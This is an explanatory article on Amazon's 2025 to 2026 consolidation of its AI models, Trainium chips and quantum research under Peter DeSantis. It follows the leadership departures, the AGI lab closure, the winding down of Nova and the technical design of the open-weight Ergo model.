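# Amazon's organization for AI models, chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis

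## The appointment and its background

Amazon is an American company best known for its online store. It also owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing business that rents computing power, storage and software to other companies over the internet. Amazon also develops artificial intelligence (AI) models, designs its own computer chips and does research toward a quantum computer, a machine that would use the physics of very small systems to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't. On 17 December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that he was putting the models, the chips and the quantum research into one new organization. He chose Peter DeSantis to lead it. DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years and had spent most of them building the cloud business.

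### The memo

In a message that Amazon also published, Jassy put DeSantis in charge of what he called "our most expansive AI models". These are the Nova models, and DeSantis also took over the team that builds them, which Amazon calls AGI, for artificial general intelligence. The same team was responsible for the models behind the Alexa voice assistant, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). DeSantis kept the chip designers he already managed. Their main products are Graviton, a general-purpose processor; Trainium, a chip for training and running AI models; and Nitro, hardware that takes networking, storage and security work off a cloud server's main processor. The new organization also included quantum computing.

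Jassy wrote that Amazon tends to start a new business wherever a customer first needs it, and to consider where it belongs in the company once it has grown. He thought several technologies had reached that point. Amazon had released Nova 2, the second generation of its Nova models, two weeks earlier at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, and its chip business was growing fast. Jassy also saw "advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure", and wanted DeSantis free to work on these technologies full time.

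The new structure fits that last reason only in part. It put models and chips under DeSantis, but most of the cloud software and the data centers stayed at AWS under its chief executive, Matt Garman, who set out his own new structure in a separate memo that GeekWire described. The two organizations would still have to negotiate to optimize across all four, and chips were now run separately from the data centers that house them. Jassy did not quantify the gains he expected or explain how quantum computing related to the rest. In an interview that Amazon published afterward, DeSantis said that a quantum computer also starts from a chip and that he expected the lessons of a decade of chipmaking to speed up its development, though he thought any effect on the world was many years off.

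The decision dates from December 2025. The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman covered the memo on the day it went out, in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025), and *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) also gives the December date. Some later accounts place the change in 2026, including AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026), which dates it to "early 2026", and Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), from its May issue, which dates it to "earlier this year".

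Jassy set no start date, however, and January is a reasonable guess for when the work began. The previous head of the models was to stay until the end of the year, and in his interview DeSantis talked of "getting the year started" with a group that still had no official name. Some of the trade coverage also came late. Shih (2026) reported the appointment on 7 January in *Amazon taps company veteran to head up new computing arm*. The two magazine profiles are imprecise on other points. Both credit DeSantis with building Amazon's new liquid-cooled AI regions, but the reorganization left that data-center work with AWS.

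### Models, tokens, training and inference

A large AI model of the kind Amazon builds is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, and the biggest have more than a trillion. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a string of numbers. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software adds one of the likely tokens to the text and runs the calculation again. A hundred-word answer takes well over a hundred rounds.

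Training sets the model's parameters. They start as random numbers, so the model's first predictions are useless. Computers then run the model over an enormous collection of text. At each token, they compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, work out which way each parameter should move to make that token more likely, and shift all the parameters a little. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. Further training on worked examples and graded tasks teaches the model to follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which Herrera calls "the everyday use of AI".

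Both jobs need special chips because they require so much arithmetic. In the simplest design, a model with N parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations. Training also has to calculate how every parameter should change, which roughly triples the total to 6N operations per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations per second without pausing would need about 190 years to finish, while ten thousand of them would need about a week.

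Inference takes a third as much computation per token as training, but it continues for as long as people use the model. Unlike training, it is often limited less by arithmetic than by how fast the hardware can fetch the parameters from memory, which it has to do to generate a single token. At two bytes each, the parameters of the model in the example take up 200 gigabytes. Serving many users at once lets them share each fetch, which is one reason large cloud companies can run models more cheaply than their customers could.

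Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of the multiplications at once. General-purpose processors are poor at that, but graphics chips happened to be good at it. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) recounts how Nvidia, which dominates the market, designed its chips to shade pixels and has since added hardware for AI over successive generations. Amazon designed Trainium for machine learning from the start.

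Training and inference also place different demands on a chip's software. Researchers who train models keep trying new designs and need software that can run them, whereas a deployed model changes slowly. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, say this is why Trainium long did well at inference and badly at research training. According to Herrera, inference is also where customers care most about price and depend least on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. A newcomer's cheaper chip therefore has its best chance in inference.

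### DeSantis's record

DeSantis joined Amazon in 1998, when most people knew it as an online bookstore. He had just finished a degree in economics and computer science at Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's biography, *Peter DeSantis*, he was general manager of the Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, when that service began in 2006. EC2 lets a customer rent a virtual server for as long as it needs one, and the rest of AWS grew around it. DeSantis later added storage, networking, monitoring and load balancing, which spreads traffic over several servers. In his interview with Amazon, he recalled that when he joined AWS, many colleagues thought it would distract the company and never amount to much. He cited this as the precedent for patience with chips, models and quantum computing.

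In 2015 DeSantis led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, the chip designer that now makes Amazon's custom chips, and he has managed it ever since. He says Amazon had no plan to become a chipmaker. At an industry conference in September 2026, he said each step had come from trying to solve a problem that customers brought to AWS (Amazon, 2026).

From 2016 DeSantis ran AWS's infrastructure: the data centers, networks, hardware and the supply chain behind them. By the time of the memo, this infrastructure covered 38 regions worldwide. In 2021 he moved to Utility Computing, the AWS division for basic services such as computing, storage, databases, analytics and messaging. He still had that job in December 2025, as a senior vice president, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Says New AI Leader Has ‘Unified Focus’*.

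This experience is useful for someone about to spend very large sums on training models. DeSantis knew what a data center costs, how to get hardware delivered in volume, and how to keep a service running reliably for customers. He also knew from Annapurna that a chip takes years to design, so its designers have to guess early what future models will look like.

Neither Jassy's memo nor Dartmouth's biography lists a post in AI research for DeSantis. Utility Computing did include what Jassy called "various AI services", but selling AI software to cloud customers differs from working out how to train a better model. DeSantis was fairly open about the gap, telling Amazon's interviewer that chips were the part of his new job he knew best. On how one model could serve businesses as different as shopping, advertising and warehouses, he said, "we're figuring this out together". Jassy had covered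 the research side by putting Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robotics and AI, in charge of the team that builds the base models. The choice of DeSantis suggests that Jassy thought Amazon's problem with models was at least as much about cost, scale and delivery as about ideas.

### Rohit Prasad and the AGI organization

Rohit Prasad ran the models before DeSantis. He had joined Amazon in 2013 to work on Alexa, became its head scientist and then took charge of the whole product. When the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a voice assistant that could set timers and play songs looked dated. According to Goldman, Amazon rushed to build a competitive language model that could revive Alexa, and in mid-2023 Jassy gave Prasad the job, with former Alexa executives in nearly all the senior positions around him. *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program*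 (2023) describes a leaked email from Jassy that had Prasad reporting directly to him. The head of the models thus reported to Jassy more than two years before the memo, while the head of the chips began doing so in December 2025.

The new team is named for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the name does not imply that the team has achieved it. People in the field generally use the term for a system that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. Prasad's definition was about as bold in 2023, when he said in Semafor's *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?* that such an AI is "capable of any tasks that you want it to do" and can learn with very little human input. By the end of 2025 his definition was more modest. He complained to GeekWire that Silicon Valley liked to portray AGI as "some kind of a god power", and said he preferred to talk about generally intelligent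 systems that customers can specialize for their own purposes. A good Nova model adapted to a bank's paperwork would come close to meeting that description. Amazon's recruitment page describes the team's work as building frontier models, meaning models near the leading edge, and the abilities that let AI agents act in the digital and physical worlds.

Prasad's team released the first Nova models in December 2024, partly to meet Amazon's own needs. Fortune (2024) quoted the explanation that the company's advertising business "needed models that can generate videos". Every team in the company could use the models, including the one rebuilding Alexa, a project Fortune called "a long, less-than-successful slog". Outside customers could use them through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from Amazon and other companies through a single programming interface. Prasad stressed that customers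 should have a choice of suppliers, and Amazon earned money from AWS whichever model they picked.

Nova 2 followed a year later, with four models covering reasoning, conversation, code, mixed media and agentic work (tasks in which a model takes a series of actions by itself). The most capable, Nova 2 Pro, accepted text, images, video and speech, up to a million tokens at a time, and answered in text. Users could set how much it reasoned before answering, and it could write and run code as it worked. One of two services released with the models, Nova Act, let customers build agents that operate websites. Amazon (2025) reported that these agents were 90% reliable on the browser tasks that early customers had automated.

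Nova Forge interested analysts more. It let a company mix its own data into a Nova model early in training, producing a private variant that Amazon calls a Novella. Most companies that want a specialized model start from a finished one. The analyst Larry Dignan, quoted by CIO Dive, argued that ready-made models are inaccurate for many business purposes, and that results from building on open models can get worse as a company adds more data. Amazon offered Forge as a solution to both problems. In his interview, DeSantis singled it out as the part of Nova that customers were responding to.

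### Praise and doubts

For about two years, reporters had been describing Amazon as behind in AI, both with Alexa and in its cloud business. Goldman recalls that in June 2024 more than a dozen employees told Fortune that Amazon had wasted Alexa's early lead, in part because the team lacked adequate data, while Prasad urged his people to "get some magic" out of the language model. Leaked documents later that year pointed to critical flaws in the delayed new version. In October 2025 Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, put AWS in "last place" in the AI cloud race, and Goldman adds that recent layoffs had fed the same worry.

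None of this is very direct evidence about Nova 2. The employees' accounts predate it by more than a year, and Shmulik was judging a cloud business that makes much of its AI money from other companies' models. GeekWire was more careful about the models themselves, calling Nova competitive on industry benchmarks but describing Amazon as a "fast follower" that trailed OpenAI and Google in public perception of its abilities.

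The models Amazon used in its own products are better evidence. Nearly three years into Amazon's work on large language models, The Information's *Amazon Tries to Move Beyond AI Basics* reported that Rufus, the shopping assistant, used a mix of Nova and models from Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, and that Kiro, Amazon's tool for writing software, used Anthropic's models and not Nova. Claude also answered some queries in the new Alexa. These teams had good reason to use an in-house model if it was good enough. The arrangement worried some people at Amazon.

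The favorable news for Amazon was mostly about computing power. Goldman notes that in the week of the memo, reporters learned Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, which was to use Trainium chips. OpenAI had already agreed to spend $38 billion on AWS computing. Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion, had agreed to train models on Trainium. Amazon was selling chips and data centers to the companies whose models it was struggling to match, and Jassy now asked DeSantis, who had built up that side of the business, to take charge of Amazon's models too.

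Jassy praised Nova, writing that Prasad's organization had built twelve "state-of-the-art" models with "industry-leading price-performance" and that tens of thousands of companies were using them. Price-performance means quality for the money, so a model can lead on that measure while being plainly weaker than the best. In that sense, Jassy's praise is close to The Information's judgment that Amazon had produced a cheap, reliable alternative which did not fully replace its rivals' flashiest models. The number of customers is also weak evidence of quality, since a company that tried Nova once counts the same as one that depends on it. "State-of-the-art" is harder to reconcile with what Amazon's software developers were using. The newsletter article *Amazon Steps Forward* did find that Nova 2 Pro rivaled models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but on selected benchmarks, and it disclosed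 that the AI researcher Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

Jassy announced Prasad's departure at the end of the memo and described it as Prasad's own decision. In his interview with GeekWire at re:Invent two weeks earlier, Prasad had called Nova Forge "a game changer" and given no hint that he was leaving. Neither GeekWire nor Goldman offered another explanation for his departure.

DeSantis took over with plans to integrate Nova more deeply into retail, Alexa, advertising and operations. By July 2026 Amazon was phasing out most of the Nova models, according to a Business Insider report cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026). Amazon said it was still investing in and supporting the Nova family.

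## How the organization is arranged and who runs it

Before December 2025, DeSantis worked within AWS and reported to Garman, while Prasad reported to Jassy. Only Jassy had authority over both the chip designers and the model builders, who might disagree about, say, which calculations the next Trainium should do fastest. Garman could settle disagreements between the chip designers and the people who ran the data centers.

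DeSantis can now settle disagreements between model builders and chip designers himself. But he and Garman both report to Jassy, the chief executive, so a disagreement about how many Trainium chips a data center should take may now have to go to Jassy.

| Work | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Prasad, reporting to Jassy | Abbeel, in DeSantis's organization |
| Custom chips | DeSantis, in AWS under Garman | DeSantis, reporting to Jassy |
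| Computing, storage and other basic cloud services | DeSantis, in AWS under Garman | The managers who had worked for DeSantis, in AWS under Garman |
| Data centers, Bedrock and cloud sales | AWS under Garman | AWS under Garman |

DeSantis lost direct control of EC2, the main outlet for his chips, when he took the new role. In the memo that Amazon published, Jassy left EC2 and the other Utility Computing services with the people already running them and gave those people a few more responsibilities.

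His counterpart at AWS also changed within months. Dave Brown, who ran AWS's computing and machine learning services, was leaving after 19 years, according to The News International's *AWS executive Dave Brown to leave Amazon after 19 years* (2026). Brown belonged to the S-team, the senior executives who advise Jassy. Amazon had promoted him to senior vice president only in April, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *亚马逊AWS资深高管布朗19年后离职* (2026). His successor from 1 August was Dave Treadwell, who had been running the technical foundations of Amazon's online store.

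### From a design to a customer

Amazon has said little publicly about who formally approves a new chip or model, but the division of work makes clear whose cooperation each one needs.

DeSantis's chip designers at Annapurna depend on AWS, which Garman runs, both for data to guide their designs and for getting finished chips to cloud customers. They begin with data on real workloads, the jobs that Amazon and its customers run on their computers. Amazon says it prefers this data to benchmarks. Much of it has to come from AWS, because customers' workloads run there. Once DeSantis's team finishes a chip, AWS has to find it space, power and network connections in a data center and offer it for rent. Customers can then use the chip by starting an instance, a rented virtual server, that includes it.

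A model takes a similar route. Abbeel's team needs a large share of AWS's computing power to train it, and AWS then sells access through Bedrock. There it competes with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, as Stan (2026) notes in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. Amazon has also invested in two of those rivals, with $33 billion in Anthropic according to Stan and $50 billion in OpenAI according to CRN's *5 Huge AWS Departures And Hires Of 2026* (2026). Garman's sales staff have little reason to push a customer who likes Claude toward an Amazon model, so DeSantis has to win those customers on quality and price. One way he can bypass Bedrock is to release a model with open weights, which customers can download and run wherever they like.

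The boundary is less clear for AI agents. AWS builds many agent products itself, including the coding tool Kiro and Quick, a set of agents for office work. It hired Jigar Thakkar, a founding member of Microsoft Teams, to lead Quick, so some of the most visible AI hiring of 2026 was on Garman's side. AWS also sells the browser-agent service Nova Act, which researchers in the AGI organization made.

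### A separate account for Annapurna

Xie and colleagues of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis describe a sharper split, writing that Annapurna now has "a distinct P&L outside of AWS". A P&L, or profit and loss account, compares what a unit earns with what it spends. A manager with their own P&L must justify spending by earnings, and has good reason to look for more customers.

They infer that Annapurna has its own account because DeSantis's organization reports to Jassy and not to Garman. That doesn't follow, since a company's top lawyer often reports to the chief executive too, without bringing in any revenue. The claim could easily be right, though. Annapurna makes a product that Amazon can put a price on, and Jassy's plan to sell Trainium3 chips to outside customers in 2027 would be hard to manage without tracking what the chips cost and bring in.

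Amazon's published accounts still divide the company into three segments, North America, International and AWS, with no line for Annapurna or anything else DeSantis runs. In the last quarter of 2025, just before his organization began work, AWS had sales of $35.6 billion and operating income of $12.5 billion, according to CRN. The whole company had sales of $213 billion and operating income of $25 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. AWS earned half of Amazon's operating income on about a sixth of its sales, but investors could not tell from those totals how much of AWS's income came from the chips.

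A company can keep many accounts for its managers and publish only a few. Suppose Annapurna spends $4,000 on a chip and charges AWS $5,000 for it, and AWS rents it out for $9,000 over its life with no other costs. In the internal accounts, Annapurna makes $1,000 and AWS makes $4,000. If Amazon's published results count Annapurna within the AWS segment, the payment between them cancels out and the segment shows a profit of $5,000. Jassy can use the internal figures, which investors never see, to judge DeSantis and Garman separately. The internal price then matters a great deal to both men, because every dollar added to it moves a dollar of profit from Garman's account to DeSantis's without changing Amazon's total.

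American accounting rules limit this. If a chief executive regularly reviews a unit's results to decide how much money to give it, the company may have to treat that unit as a segment. It generally has to publish the segment's results only if the unit makes up at least a tenth of the company's revenue, profit or assets. In late 2025, a tenth of Amazon's quarterly sales was about $21 billion, and a tenth of its quarterly operating income was $2.5 billion. Jassy could therefore review separate results for Annapurna every month long before Amazon had to publish them.

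### Abbeel, Luan and the San Francisco lab

Two of the leading researchers DeSantis inherited, Abbeel and David Luan, came to Amazon in 2024 through deals in which it licensed a start-up's technology and hired its leaders without buying the company. Abbeel came from Covariant, a robotics company he had co-founded. Luan had run Adept, which was building AI agents, after holding senior research and engineering jobs at OpenAI and Google.

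Abbeel's team builds the base model, the general model from which Amazon makes more specialized ones. Jassy explained the choice of Abbeel by citing his expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting its parameters to raise the score. He also wrote that Abbeel would continue his work with Amazon's robotics team. That work is closely related, since Covariant had built what Jassy called the first commercial foundation model for robots. Goldman adds that Abbeel is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

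Luan ran the AGI Lab in San Francisco, which also had staff in Boston. Amazon opened it in December 2024 with several dozen people from Adept. Its mission was narrower than its name implies. Amazon said at the time that the lab would first develop the abilities that "useful AI agents" need. Nova Act was its main product. Luan was proud of how fast his team had turned research into a full AWS service, whose customers included the car rental company Hertz and the password manager 1Password.

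On 24 February 2026 Luan announced that he would leave at the end of that week, though CRN's later list of departures puts his exit in March. Bonifield (2026), in *Amazon’s AGI lab leader is leaving*, reports that Luan wrote that Amazon had offered him chances to take on more areas, but that "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities. He also wrote that DeSantis would look after the team well, but people rarely criticize an employer when they leave, so this is weak evidence. His reason for leaving is more informative, because it suggests that he expected to spend more of his time on research somewhere else.

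The lab lasted about five months after he left. The Information, as cited by GeekWire, reported that the lab had about 80 people at its peak and that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had left. In July Amazon confirmed that it was closing the San Francisco site. Nova Act stayed on sale, and a spokesperson said that Abbeel's research would continue and that affected employees could look for other jobs at the company.

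### The July job cuts

The closure was part of a larger round of cuts on 22 July 2026, when Amazon eliminated jobs across the AGI organization. It was the latest in a series of small reductions since January, when Amazon cut 16,000 jobs company-wide. Amazon did not disclose how many people lost their jobs in July. *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that employees under Adeeb Shanaa, the vice president for AGI data services, and Vishal Sharma, the vice president for AGI information, said on online forums that the cuts had affected them. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) reports that the cuts also affected staff in model customization and in post-training, the further training of a base model.

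These accounts give a rough idea of where the cuts were made, but not of how large they were. Forum posts come only from people who choose to write them, and a post could come from someone on a team of five or a team of two hundred.

*Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) cites an Amazon spokesperson as saying that building large AI models was still among the company's most important work. The spokesperson said Amazon was "sharpening our focus" on what mattered most to customers so that it could move faster. Laid-off workers in the United States got 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding a new job and possibly severance pay. The statement didn't name the projects Amazon was giving up.

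Those turned out to include most of the Nova models. Business Insider reported a week later that Amazon was moving engineers and computing power to Abbeel's team. Some of the people left behind were unsure what the plan was. *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, 李's Chinese account of that report, says several employees saw great uncertainty about where Nova was heading.

### How Frontier Model Research got its name

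By then the team was called Frontier Model Research, or FMR (Constantin, 2026). Constantin's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* and The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* both describe it as new.

The name is older than that. In his December memo, Jassy had written that Abbeel would lead "our frontier model research team", in lower case, which implies that such a team already existed under Prasad. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, writes that Amazon assembled FMR eleven months before December 2026, which fits Abbeel's arrival. Most likely, Abbeel took over an existing group in January, rebuilt it and got most of the AGI organization's resources by the summer, and the description of the team's work became its name. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December under the byline "Amazon Frontier Model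 Research (FMR)", and the team had named its in-house set of tests FMR-Bench.

### Narrower focus or lost talent

Within eight months of the memo, Amazon had lost its agent lab, the lab's head and the head of its AI models. Observers disagreed about what these losses meant.

The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* treats the closure as a retreat, saying the company "has stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself" and would rather sell computing power and other companies' models. But the article wrongly places DeSantis's takeover after Luan's exit, when it came two months before. It also assumes that the AGI Lab built Amazon's most capable models, when the lab worked on agents and Abbeel was responsible for the base models. GeekWire was more careful, noting that the AGI group as a whole had always worked more on frontier models than on AGI in the industry's sense.

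Amazon said the reason was focus. PYMNTS's *Amazon Narrows AI Ambitions as Retail Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) similarly describes the company as moving its AI spending toward areas where it was already strong. In June, DeSantis had told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work, and that he hoped they would be "in the conversation about leading models" within a year. A company in that position could reasonably decide that one strong model was worth more than a video generator, an image generator and several middling language models.

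Ergo is the best evidence so far against the idea that Amazon had given up, because a company that had given up would not have trained a model with more than a trillion parameters. FMR released it at re:Invent, as the July reports had predicted. On FMR's own software-engineering tests, it beat every other open-weight model but trailed the best closed ones by about 20 points.

It is much weaker evidence on whether the departures did harm. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design "very conservative", with no new ideas in its architecture since early 2025, and they praise FMR for its restraint and its focus on getting the training data right. A well-run team that had chosen its priorities might build such a model, but so might a team that had lost some of the people most likely to try something new. Luan boasted that Adept's people and technology now drive the work on computer-using agents at every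 major lab. If that is even partly true, Amazon lost people its rivals valued.

The timing makes Ergo even harder to interpret. A model of this size takes months to prepare and train, so FMR had probably done much of the work before the July cuts. Abbeel's next model will depend more on the people who stayed.

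## The models, from Nova to Ergo

The Nova models that DeSantis inherited were closed and together handled text, images, video and speech. Ergo, the first model from FMR, reads and writes only text, and anyone can download it. During 2026 Amazon gave up much of the range of its own models to concentrate on software engineering and agents.

### Nova during 2026

Nova looked respectable at the start of the year. In Amazon's own tests, summarized in *Amazon Steps Forward*, the preview version of Nova 2 Pro equaled or beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 16 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. Including ties in these counts makes Nova look stronger, and Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model, below Opus. Still, a customer choosing a model that December had some reason to try Nova.

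That reason weakened quickly. Nova 2 Omni, the family's mixed-media model, cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. By April 2026, only five months after its release, it ranked 104th of 351 models on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, according to Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Omni (medium)*. Omni wasn't the strongest Nova model, so its rank understates the family's performance.

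A model family like Nova is expensive to keep current. A video generator needs different data, training runs and tests from a language model, and both draw on the same limited supply of chips and engineers. This expense is one likely reason Amazon began winding down most of the family in July.

Ergo doesn't replace everything Amazon was winding down. It can't take images, screenshots or diagrams as input, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. A company that used Nova to read scanned invoices or make advertising videos still needs Nova or another company's model. So does anyone building an agent that works by looking at a screen.

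To customize a model with Nova Forge, companies added their data early in training, but with Ergo they have to add it to a finished model. If the argument for Forge was right, a heavily customized Ergo will have the weakness that Forge was meant to fix. Ergo's advantage is that customers can keep the customized model and run it anywhere.

### Why Amazon released the weights

*AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo was the first open-weight model Amazon had built from scratch, though it already offered more than 100 from other companies through Bedrock. Amazon wrote at the launch that it opened the weights because of customer demand. Customers had said that open weights "put them in control of their AI" because they could run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

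They also wanted an American open-weight model (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo's closest rival in Amazon's tests. DeSantis said the demand for a US provider came from worries about security, regulation and continuity of supply (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the developer, so the worry about supply applies mainly to future versions, which matter to a company that builds its software around one family of models.

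Cost was pushing customers the same way. Millward cites a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini in which 59% of senior executives said their AI spending had gone well over budget, by 24% on average. The data company Databricks runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to different models. Open-weight models' share of tokens on that gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. These figures cover only one company's customers and count tokens, not dollars. Open models are usually cheap, so their share of spending was probably smaller.

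Amazon also had commercial reasons for making Ergo open, which it didn't emphasize. A closed model weaker than Claude would have been hard to sell in a catalog that includes Claude. Among open models, Amazon can rank near the top. It also gives up less than it might seem by releasing the weights, because most customers will find Ergo too big to run themselves.

TrustList lists a full-precision download of 2.22 terabytes, an eight-bit version of 1.17 terabytes and a four-bit version of 626 gigabytes. Even the smallest needs several AI chips just to hold the parameters. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) concludes that Ergo will be hard to run on a company's own premises, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easy it will be at first, because Amazon optimized the model for its own chips. Many customers will therefore pay AWS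 to run the model for them. They still gain some bargaining power, since another cloud company could host it.

In *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta (2026) argues that some businesses knowingly accept a weaker model and pay more to run it themselves just to keep their data in house.

### Experts and active parameters

Ergo is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It passes the list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Most of a large model's parameters are in the feed-forward blocks.

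In an ordinary transformer, every token uses every parameter. Ergo is a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Xie and colleagues, Ergo has 256 routed experts, 8 of which run for any given token, plus one shared expert that always runs.

The calculation in such a layer goes as follows:

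1. A small network called the router gives each of the 256 experts a score for the token.
2. The software picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert each process the token.
4. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to the experts that the router scored higher.

The next token may go to eight different experts, and the model selects experts again in the next layer. There are about 410 trillion ways to pick eight experts from 256, so the model can combine its parameters very differently for a line of Python and a clause in a contract. Training determines what each expert does, and the results rarely match subjects such as law or chemistry. The shared expert can learn what is useful for nearly every token, so that the other 256 don't each have to learn it.

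Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. It runs nine of its 257 experts for each token, or 3.5%. The share of parameters used is higher because every token also uses the parts of the model outside the experts, such as attention. If all the experts are the same size, about 38 billion of the active parameters belong to experts and about 17 billion to everything else.

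At two operations per parameter used, Ergo needs about 110 billion operations to process a token. A model of the same size without experts would need 2.2 trillion, or twenty times as many. The hardware still has to hold all 1.1 trillion parameters, because the next token could need any of them. When a server handles many users at once, their tokens together use most of the experts, so the chips still have to fetch most of the model from memory.

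### Attention over a million tokens

Ergo can take in 1,048,576 tokens at a time, enough for a large collection of source code. At that length attention becomes expensive.

For each token, an attention block calculates a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information to look for in other tokens, and the key and value represent the information the token can provide to them. The block compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving the best matches the most weight. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The hardware keeps all the keys and values in memory to avoid recalculating them for every new token. Ergo uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so there is less to store.

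The larger saving comes from attending to fewer tokens. In a global attention layer, each token can attend to all the tokens before it, while in a sliding-window layer it can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent ones. Ergo has three sliding-window layers for every global one.

If the window were 4,096 tokens, three sliding-window layers and one global layer would make about 3 × 4,096 + 1,048,576 = 1,060,864 comparisons per head at the end of a full context. Four global layers would make 4,194,304, about four times as many. The window size hardly matters at this length, because the global layer makes nearly all the comparisons.

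A sliding-window layer can't access a function defined 200,000 tokens earlier, but the global layers can retrieve that information for the layers above. This works well when most of the context a token needs is nearby, as is generally true in prose and code. It is riskier for tasks that depend on many distant details at once, since only a quarter of the layers can access them.

### The activation and the residual gate

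Each expert multiplies its input by a table of numbers, applies a simple function to every result, and multiplies by another table. The function in the middle is the activation. Without it, the two multiplications would collapse into one and the model could learn much less. Ergo's activation is ReLU-squared:

f(x) = max(0, x)²

A result of −3 becomes 0, a result of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and a result of 2 becomes 4. Most open models use a more complicated activation, SwiGLU, which multiplies the input by two tables and uses one of the results to scale the other. SwiGLU therefore needs three tables per expert instead of Ergo's two, so an Ergo expert with the same dimensions has a third fewer parameters.

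Xie and colleagues think the main benefit is speed. The function is simple enough for a chip to apply in the same pass as the multiplication, without writing intermediate results to memory. It also turns every negative number into exactly zero, so suitable software can skip multiplying by those zeros. The researchers trace the design's popularity to public contests to train a small language model as fast as possible and to Nvidia's Nemotron models, and say that no open model at the frontier had been using it.

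The residual gate deals with how layers pass on their results. In a standard transformer, a block receives a list of numbers, h, called the residual stream. It calculates an adjustment, x, and adds it, so the new stream is h + x. This helps training because information can travel through a deep model without every layer having to reproduce it.

But the numbers tend to grow. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances (Bienaymé's identity). If the stream starts with a variance of 1 and each of 80 blocks adds an uncorrelated adjustment with a variance of 1, the stream ends with a variance of 81, and its typical values are nine times as large as at the start. As the stream grows, each new adjustment makes less difference to it.

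A gate weights the two parts before adding them, so the new stream is a·h + b·x. Its variance is a² times the variance of h plus b² times the variance of x. If both variances are 1, the new variance is also 1 whenever a² + b² = 1, as with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 (0.64 + 0.36 = 1). Xie and colleagues write that both inputs to Ergo's gate meet the conditions of the identity. In practice, this is probably only approximately true, because each block calculates its adjustment from the stream.

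Ergo also rescales the numbers before and after each block, and does the same to the queries and keys inside every attention head. These steps keep training stable and make the model easier to compress. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so if a few of the model's numbers are enormous, the rest are rounded to one or two of those values and lose their detail.

### A conservative design

Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design conservative because it leaves out two lines of research pursued since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. One addresses the way attention can concentrate on a few tokens, and the other develops richer connections between layers than a single residual stream. Ergo's activation function and gate are unusual, however.

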